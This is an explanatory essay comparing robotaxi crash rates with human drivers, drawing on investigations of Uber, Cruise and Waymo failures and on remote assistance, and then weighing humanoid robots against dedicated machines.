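The human benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right benchmark for asking what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but not for a passenger whose alternative is a sober, experienced taxi driver. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate for them.

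A rough test is to assume, only for illustration, that careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver. The overall ratio in the IIHS study would then rise from 0.32 to 0.64, so Waymo would still have about a third fewer crashes than careful drivers. In San Francisco, using the IIHS benchmark, it would have about 30% more. Waymo's lead over a careful driver would therefore depend heavily on the city and on who chose the benchmark.

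Swiss Re also provides a little evidence on careful drivers. Trained staff drove Waymo cars by hand for 14.4 million miles while collecting data, and had 45% fewer injury claims per mile than the general population, though there were so few claims that the difference could be chance. If that figure is about right, trained drivers achieve roughly half the reduction in injury claims that the software did.

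### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a long record contains only a few. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles:

4,895 / 221,992 million miles = 0.022 per million miles

At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 0.022 × 50 = 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none in the study period, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 33% chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none over the same distance.

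By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than five times as far, and the same rate predicts about six fatal crashes. News reports describe two involving a driverless Waymo before that date:

- In January 2025 a fast-moving vehicle slammed into a line of cars at a traffic light in San Francisco. It killed a passenger in one of them and a dog. One of the six vehicles it struck was an empty Waymo that was standing still. According to NBC Bay Area, federal records show no earlier fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
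- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and had given way to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another car hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to the Waymo spokesperson whom Boing Boing (2025) quotes.

If those are the only two fatal crashes, a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If there were a third, the chance of doing as well or better would be about 15%. The record therefore favours Waymo but is not conclusive, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles. The Waymo did not run into anybody in either crash, but the human figure of 0.022 also includes drivers who did not run into anybody.

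A third death happened after the period that Waymo's figures cover, and in Dallas, which is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison. Police said that in August 2026 a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). These deaths do not include the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, because that car had a safety driver.

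Waymo has used simulation to try to make up for the shortage of data. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with the Waymo Driver. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the system would not repeat the mistakes that usually kill people, but a simulation of past human crashes cannot include new kinds of mistakes that only a computer would make.

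Before the IIHS study came out, the journalist David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that there are also many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. His title is still correct about deaths but no longer about injuries, at least for Waymo on city streets.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

No other company has a record that can be compared with human drivers in the same way. Tesla's Austin service comes closest. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in roughly 800,000 miles, or about 17.5 per million miles.

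Tesla's rate isn't comparable with the 1.28 crashes per million miles that IIHS calculated for Waymo, because IIHS removed minor crashes and kept only about a sixth of Waymo's reports. The closest like-for-like figure is Waymo's total before that removal, which was 372 reported crashes on public roads in 50 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate is more than twice as high, and even the low end of its plausible range, given 14 crashes, is 9.6 per million, which is above Waymo's rate.

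Several differences make this comparison rough, and the largest should have helped Tesla. Its service opened a few days after NHTSA relaxed the reporting rule, so Tesla could leave out minor scrapes that Waymo had to report in earlier years. For most of those miles, Tesla also had an employee in the car who could step in. But the mileage is approximate, Tesla's total may include crashes off public roads, and a new service in one city is likely to do worse than a mature one. The early figures suggest that Tesla started well behind Waymo, but they do not show that its robotaxis are worse than human drivers, because nobody records human scrapes this thoroughly.

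Tesla has since filed more reports, which include eight crashes involving the Cybercab. Calculating a crash rate from that number requires the mileage of the Cybercab alone, and miles driven with supervised Full Self-Driving cannot substitute for it. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had about four police-reported crashes over the one million unsupervised miles reported at the Cybercab's launch.

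The IIHS study gives only crash counts for Zoox and Cruise. The researchers judged that a person might have reported 10 of Zoox's 53 reported crashes to the police, and 50 of Cruise's 141. Cruise's share was about twice Waymo's, so a typical Cruise report described a worse crash. Without mileage, this cannot show whether Cruise crashed more often than Waymo. Zoox's crashes date from before it offered public rides, so they are a poor guide to its present service.

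Jang's study does not need mileage, so it can include these companies, but it has too little data on them. Depending on how Jang defines a driverless car, Waymo accounts for either 79% or nearly all of the driverless crashes in 2021 to 2024, and most of the rest are Cruise's. With Waymo left out, the automated cars were still much less likely than human drivers to run into the back of another vehicle, but the interval for that result runs from zero to nearly half the human figure.

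China's robotaxi fleets are large, and Baidu's Apollo Go has driven on a scale similar to Waymo's. But China has no public database of crashes by operator like NHTSA's, so outsiders have only what the companies choose to announce. In late 2025 Baidu said that its cars averaged one airbag deployment about every 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars and 0.29 counting airbags in any vehicle in the crash. Apollo Go's rate would be about three times Waymo's if Baidu meant the first measure, but a little over half of Waymo's if it meant the second. There is also no human benchmark for the Chinese streets where Apollo Go drives.

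## Robotaxi failures and the driver's other jobs

Crash rates don't include cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone or stops in front of a fire engine. They also count a collision the same whether the car then stays put or drives on with somebody underneath. Taxi drivers prevent many such problems, and they also shut doors, obey police officers and help people with their bags. Without a driver, another person or a machine has to do this work.

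Federal investigators have examined four well-known failures in enough detail to distinguish three possible causes: the sensors missed something, the software misinterpreted good data, or the car needed a person and did not have one.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

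The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 45 mph, and needed about 29 metres to stop. But the software classed her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a cyclist. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not work out that she was walking steadily across the road.

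The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and to rely on the operator instead. The car was then travelling at about 43 mph (19.2 metres a second), roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. With hard braking from that moment, the speed at impact would have been

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 7.8 metres a second, or about 17 mph

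The car hit her at 39 mph.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber, which had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked the recordings of its operators. Uber later turned Volvo's braking back on, restored the second operator, and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove.

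The sensing worked but the judgement failed. The person in the driver's seat made no difference because they were not watching.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, and the Nissan's human driver fled. Cruise hired a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

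| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps onto the crossing while the Cruise car accelerates through 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; its speed is now 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 before | The software predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could collide, but does not consider a collision between them |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
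| 0.78 before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 before | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good |

The car would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Exponent thought that a human could not have reacted that fast, though some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation. Koopman adds that the car had been speeding up towards a pedestrian in its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. California traffic law requires drivers to slow down in that situation.

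The second failure set the robotaxi apart from a person more than the first did. The lidar could not cover the area right against the bumper, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic. A camera on the left side recorded the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a pedestrian's. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

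A person in the car would have helped most in this case. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. No one at Cruise is known to have called the emergency services, and a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

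Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would stay still in the same situation. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles that Waymo has now driven.

Cruise's response to the crash harmed the company more than the crash itself. Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

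### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and on an undivided road this applies in both directions. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some set off again too early.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting other road users' behaviour, which sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it. The car then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December.

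Austin's school district wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the update was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the district had counted five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but violations continued into 2026.

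The incident of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. An empty Waymo approached a school bus in Austin from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which still had its stop arms out (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did.

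In this incident the software correctly decided to stop, and a person's advice led it to reverse that decision. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or was looking at outdated images. Neither explanation is likely, because the Waymo agents without American licences work overseas, and the bus had its signals out the whole time, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made little difference to what the agent saw.

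Another Waymo passed a stopped Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Austin has documented 19 violations and Atlanta six, most of them after Waymo said it had finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

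Other Waymo recalls in 2026 also involved judgement. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Cars could also enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. A petitioner has also sent NHTSA three videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency is deciding whether to investigate and has made no finding (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

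### The child in Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner. The girl had got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the road and run across from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026)).

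Waymo says the car braked hard and was moving at under 6 mph when it hit her (Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026)). She stood up, walked to the pavement and had minor injuries. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. No outside body has confirmed that estimate, but a computer starts braking sooner than a person, so the car plausibly did better than most drivers would have at the same speed.

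If the Waymo had kept to the school-zone speed of 15 mph for another 40 feet, then braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just before reaching her. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day, the school and the children nearby (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The collision had not led to a recall by early November. Better sensors might not have helped much, because the SUV hid the girl. Any fault was probably in judgement, since many parents would have driven more slowly past a queue of cars dropping off children.

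The aftermath went much better than in the Cruise case. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

### Remote assistance

A human taxi driver handles anything unusual on the spot, while robotaxi companies do much of this work from offices. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a route, and the car's software still does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents respond to requests from the cars and do not monitor the fleet continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines. A specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight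 of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

Remote operation, in which a distant person controls the car directly, is much rarer. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but had done so only in training (Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*).

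All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. California's data give a partial count for Waymo. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the state, which is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is moving.

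The companies also gave Markey very different figures for the delay in the connection between car and office:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American staff | 150 milliseconds | |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the office, 80 back | |
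| Zoox | | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for an answer about a road closure. It matters more when someone is operating the car remotely, because a car at 10 mph moves more than a metre in 0.3 seconds. No remote helper could have braked in time for the girl in Santa Monica, so the car has to handle emergencies like that by itself. The Cruise crash is a reason to follow Koopman's recommendation that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for a person to look before it moves.

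### A junction in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars did this at once that responses were delayed, and cars waiting in the road held up traffic. Waymo suspended the service. The company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, and it later changed the software to account for known power cuts.

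Waymo seems to have enough agents for a normal day. Its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week in February, which at the California rate means about 19,600 stops a week, or fewer than two an hour for each of the 70 agents. But the agents can fall behind when requests are not independent. If 500 cars ask for help at once and each answer takes a minute, the agents need about seven minutes to reach the last car. Five hundred human drivers would each have dealt with their own junction without waiting for help.

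### Police, firefighters and traffic offences

A police officer can shout at a driver or wave them on. Robotaxi companies design their cars to respond to hand signals, and they also give emergency crews a phone line and a way to speak to staff through the car. After the Cruise crash, rescuers spoke through the car to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman.

This has not always worked. San Francisco officials complained repeatedly in 2022 and 2023 that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews, and in August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires a voice link between the car and a person. It also lets emergency officials send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order on to its fleet within two minutes. This could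 be faster than redirecting human drivers one at a time, if the cars follow the order.

Robotaxis were hard to ticket because many states' traffic rules assumed a human driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Under California's new law, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. Texas already treats the owner of the automated system as the driver under its traffic law.

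A traffic ticket changes one driver's behaviour at best, whereas Waymo changed the behaviour of more than 3,000 cars within two weeks of starting its school-bus update. Updates can also spread mistakes, as a faulty release in August had put the same mistake into the whole fleet.

### Doors, breakdowns and passengers

Waymo's Jaguars cannot close their own doors, so a passenger who leaves one ajar strands the car. Waymo has paid people nearby to shut them. Workers on the roadside-help app Honk in Los Angeles reported earning a little over $20 for this, and a DoorDash courier in Atlanta was offered $11.25. The Cybercab, Waymo's Ojai and Zoox's vehicle have powered doors, which solve the problem.

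A robotaxi with a flat tyre or a failed computer needs someone to come to it. Cruise had contractors in San Francisco for this, and they reached the scene of the October 2023 crash in 10 to 15 minutes. A taxi driver would already have been there, although drivers often have to call a tow truck too.

Helping passengers is the hardest job to replace. Support staff can speak to a passenger through the car's loudspeakers and call an ambulance, but they cannot lift a suitcase, fold a walking frame or take somebody's arm. For wheelchair users, who are among those most in need of a person's help, Waymo has arranged accessible vans with human drivers.

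### Miles with nobody on board

From July to September 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, 47.9% of them without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Miles with no ride assigned rose by half, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The cause isn't clear from the data, but Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or spread them less efficiently while freeway service was returning.

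Studies of American cities have often found that ride-hailing cars with human drivers also travel around 40% of their miles empty. Waymo's figure for the spring was therefore ordinary, and its latest one is somewhat high. Waymo compares less well with private cars, because someone who drives to work doesn't need a car to come and pick them up. Each mile that a Waymo passenger travelled in California required 1 / 0.521 = 1.92 miles of driving.

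Most of the safety gain probably remains even with this much extra driving. Waymo's injury crash rate per mile is 18% of its human benchmark, so the ratio per passenger mile would be 0.18 × 1.92 = 0.35, still 65% below the benchmark.

Empty cars also have nobody on board to notice a mistake. The Cruise car, the Waymo in the January school-bus incident and the one in Santa Monica were all unoccupied. A passenger in the Cruise car might have heard the impact and pressed the button to stop the trip. Companies cannot rely on passengers for this, but they lose an informal safeguard when a car travels empty.

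### Would a body in the seat have helped?

A humanoid driver running the same software would have made most of the same mistakes, because arms and legs would not have improved its decisions. It too could have misclassified Herzberg, set off in front of the school bus, or passed the Santa Monica school at 17 mph. Humans were not reliable in these cases either, since Uber's operator was watching television and five people drove past the Austin bus.

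Sensors that cover the underside of the car, and a rule to wait after any collision, would cost less than a humanoid driver and protect a person under the car sooner. The Cruise case is still the best argument for a humanoid, because a human driver would have got out and looked under the car. But a humanoid would look only if its software detected signs that somebody might be there, and that software could have kept the car still without a humanoid.

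The remaining jobs need hands for a few minutes at a time. Powered doors remove one of these jobs, and a visiting crew can change a tyre or move a broken-down car. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars carried a robot for these jobs, nearly all the robots would be idle nearly all the time. A crew has to travel to the car, so the companies need enough people on the street. They also need enough remote staff for the worst day.

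An old person who needs help walking from the front door to the car is different, because they need it on every trip. They can ask for it when booking, so a company could send a helper on those rides and leave the seat free on the others. For now that helper has to be a person, and a humanoid that could do the job would not need to drive.

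## What the car shows about the shape of other robots

A helper who opens doors and carries bags doesn't need to drive, because the car can do that itself. People often extend this into a general rule that the sensors and control should go into the machine that does the work, rather than into an artificial person who operates it. The rule favours dedicated robots, which have a body shaped for one task. Humanoid makers want general-purpose robots, which do many tasks with one body, and they think a human shape suits this best.

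### When the rule works

The rule works best for jobs that resemble driving. In these jobs, people already use a powered machine, so engineers only have to add sensors, a computer and perhaps a few motors. The computer also has few things to control, as in a car, where it controls only steering and speed.

The job also has to be common enough to pay for a special design:

cost per machine = parts and assembly + (design cost / number sold)

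A design that costs $50 million adds $5 million to the price of each machine if the maker sells ten, but $50 if it sells a million.

Finally, ordinary use of a car produces training data. Sankaet Pathak, who runs the humanoid robot company Foundation, points out in Sacra's *Deployment First for Humanoid Robotics* that a car is useful even when it can't drive itself, but a robot that can't do its job is not. A carmaker can therefore sell millions of cars with cameras and learn from their drivers, while a factory has little reason to keep a robot that is still learning.

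Here is how driving and five other jobs compare:

| Job | Powered machine already in use? | Outputs | Data from ordinary use | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | Steering and speed | Plenty | Mostly people, and some self-driving cars |
| Operating a lift | Yes | Up and down, doors | Hardly needed | The lift |
| Ploughing a field | Yes | Steering, speed, the plough | Some | Tractors, with a person for other tasks |
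| Moving boxes in a warehouse | Yes, for parts of the job | Few for each machine | Some | People, dedicated robots and a few humanoids |
| Washing dishes | Not before the dishwasher | Pump, heater, valves | Hardly needed | Dishwashers, which people load |
| Tidying a home | No | Dozens of joints | Very little | People |

All six jobs are common, so the differences lie in the other conditions.

### Lifts, tractors and warehouses

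Early lifts had an operator who started the lift with a handle, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. Engineers replaced the operator with switches in the shaft and circuits that stored which buttons passengers had pressed, so nothing had to move the handle any more.

Push-button lifts existed by the 1890s, but many large buildings kept their operators until after the Second World War. In *Beyond the CES hype*, the AI professor Jason Corso (2026) calls the lift the first autonomous vehicle and argues that operators stayed on board because passengers had to learn to trust it. Lifts hardly needed training data, because engineers can foresee nearly everything that might go wrong inside a closed shaft. Data matters much more on roads, where the surroundings keep changing.

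Asimov's roboticist Gerrigel wanted one robot to run all of a farm's machines, but farmers have bought machines that are themselves automated. Tractors have steered themselves by satellite for about two decades, and John Deere's autonomous tractors use sixteen cameras to sense the field, according to adlrocha. Somebody still has to attach the plough, fill the seed hopper and clear blockages. A humanoid might do those jobs one day, but it would not need to drive the tractor.

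People picked soft fruit such as strawberries by hand, so there was no suitable machine to automate. Engineers built arms with cameras that can find a ripe strawberry behind a leaf, and the arms are simple because each picks only one kind of fruit. adlrocha reports that the number of fruit farms with autonomous harvesters rose from 950 in 2021 to more than 4,300 in 2024.

Another reason warehouses suit dedicated robots is that the owner can change the building to fit the machines. Boston Dynamics makes both a humanoid, Atlas, which can do backflips, and Stretch, which has a single arm on a wheeled base and moves boxes. In October 2024, Axios' *Tesla's robots and self-driving cars vs. the world* judged Stretch the better robot for factories and warehouses. Rodney Brooks's company Robust AI also sells wheeled warehouse robots. They have no remote operators, and a worker can redirect one by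 grabbing its handlebar. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks contrasts this with Waymo's several crews of human helpers.

Dedicated machines leave gaps between them, however. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, has worked for the logistics company GXO, lifting plastic boxes off mobile robots and putting them on conveyors (Sacra). The mobile robots and the conveyors both run without a person, but something has to move the boxes between them. A fixed arm could probably do this too if the owner were willing to change the layout, whereas the humanoid can work with the existing one.

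### Dishwashers and tidying

People who wash dishes by hand don't use a powered machine that engineers could automate, so inventors changed the task. A dishwasher sprays all the plates at once in a closed box, so it needs no arms. The rule therefore also covers jobs for which engineers can invent a new machine.

A person still has to clear the table, load the dishwasher and put everything away. These steps need hands, because a wine glass, a frying pan and a bunch of forks each need a different grip.

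Tidying a home consists almost entirely of steps like these. No powered machine does it, the objects and rooms differ in every home, and nobody has a large record of the forces that hands use to do it. Dedicated machines do only some of the other housework. Brooks says a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but a robot vacuum cleaner relies on someone to pick up the socks first. He also says no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. The demonstrations he has seen take place in "homes" with wide, clear walkways and no people.

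The rule fails in the home, where it would require a separate machine for socks, toys, cups and everything else. One robot that can handle them all makes more sense, but it doesn't need to look like a person. On a single floor, two arms on a wheeled base could reach most of the things a humanoid could. The best argument for legs is that they can climb stairs.

Price also matters. 1X offers its home humanoid, NEO, for $20,000 or $500 a month, according to Newcomer's *The humanoid robot delusion*, which doubts that NEO can do the promised chores and says deliveries are late. If NEO saved its owner an hour of work every day, the rent would come to about $16 an hour. The owner would probably still keep the dishwasher, which washes plates faster and more cheaply than a robot at the sink.

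### The case for one human-shaped body

*Humanoid Robots*, a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, summarizes supporters' arguments for humanoids. They argue that only a robot that can do many tasks justifies the high cost of developing and buying it, and that this robot should have a humanlike body because people have built their surroundings for the human body. The chief executive of Figure, an American humanoid maker, says the world could have either millions of different robots or "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks".

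Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion. Nvidia, which sells the chips that train and run robots, also promotes humanoids, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called "physical AI" the next wave of AI (Financial Times). Both companies have a large financial stake in humanoids succeeding.

Figure also makes an argument about data, which may be stronger than its argument about tools. A humanoid sees from roughly the same height as a person and has similar joints, so it could learn from ordinary videos of people doing chores. A video of fingers buttoning a shirt is much less useful for training a machine with a suction cup. Tesla has taken the same approach. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* cites a press report that Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up.

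Brooks thinks this is the wrong data. Video records how hands move, but not what they feel or how hard they press. He describes an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long, although she could see what she was doing. A human hand has about 17,000 light-touch receptors, and no robot hand comes close.

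He also compares touch with speech, images and text, areas where AI has learned well from large amounts of data. Engineers had spent decades building ways to record and transmit sounds and pictures before anyone trained AI on them, but they have nothing comparable for touch.

A reader of Brooks's essay replied that sceptics once argued in a similar way that a computer could not master words without experience of the things they refer to. Chatbots then learned language from text alone. This is a good objection, and Brooks may be underestimating what a robot can learn from video and a weak sense of touch. But the same reader added that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while nobody has as much data on dexterity.

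Matthias Plappert, another doubter, knows from experience how difficult robot hands are. He was on the OpenAI team that taught one to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019, and it solved the hardest scrambles in about a fifth of its attempts.

Brooks has no objection to robots, or even to the word "humanoid". He built humanoids at MIT, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories. He expects successful humanoids to gradually get wheels, grippers, different numbers of arms and eyes in odd places, and he expects people to go on calling them humanoids. He also has a commercial interest, because he sells the wheeled alternative.

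Many robotics researchers disagree with him. Chris Paxton, who works on AI for robots, told readers he didn't agree with the essay (Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*). In *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, Paxton is optimistic that useful home robots will arrive within a couple of years, though he expects that to take a lot of work.

### What humanoids are doing now

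In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) listed twelve doubts about humanoid makers' claims. He wrote that the robots had not demonstrated any practical work, that their batteries lasted minutes instead of hours, and that they could not recharge themselves. Some of this was too harsh. Figure's robots had worked for more than 1,000 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing parts with better than 99% accuracy (adlrocha). UBTech's Walker S2, a Chinese humanoid that carries loads on production lines, can swap its own battery.

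But these jobs are narrow, and even at 99%, a robot that places one part a minute for ten hours would misplace six of its 600 parts each day. Somebody can correct a misplaced car part. Corso thinks a home robot has to work safely 99.999% of the time, because its mistakes include missed pills and burners left on. That allows a thousandth as many mistakes as 99% does.

Scientific American reports that engineers still keep most robots in clearly defined spaces and give each a single job to do well. Newcomer notes that Figure had not deployed its robots at scale despite its $39 billion valuation.

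Tesla started building Optimus on its Fremont production line this autumn, and most of a line for a million robots a year is in place. It gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Musk expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, once Tesla has improved the hands, the AI and the robot's durability. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear without healing as skin does (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla's earlier target of 50,000 robots in 2026 now looks out of reach.

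Tesla's difficulties support the Financial Times' view that hardware, as well as software, is holding humanoids back. Figure's chief executive has argued that the main challenge is general-purpose intelligence, not manufacturing.

China is moving faster, at least in the number of designs. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total. The government aims to be able to deploy them by the ten thousand by the end of 2026. The number of models does not measure how much useful work the robots do.

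Boston Dynamics, which makes Stretch, also expects to start large-scale manufacture of humanoids, which its owner, Hyundai, plans to use for industrial work (Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*). So the company that doubters cite for its box-moving robot now seems to expect a market for both shapes. If the humanoids are still working at Hyundai after the publicity has passed, that will be better evidence that they are useful than any demonstration. The Financial Times recalls Pepper, a humanoid that SoftBank backed with similar excitement in 2014 and stopped making in 2021 after 27,000 units.

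For now, dedicated robots have by far the better record on repetitive jobs. The case for humanoids is strongest where tasks vary from hour to hour, but they have not yet proved themselves there.

### How much carries over from driving

Musk has argued since he announced Optimus in 2021 that Tesla's cars are already robots, so the company can use the same cameras, chips and AI in a humanoid. This is partly plausible, because a robot that walks through a factory has to recognise people, estimate distances and plan a path, much as a car does. Tesla plans to put its next car computer, AI5, into Optimus around April 2027.

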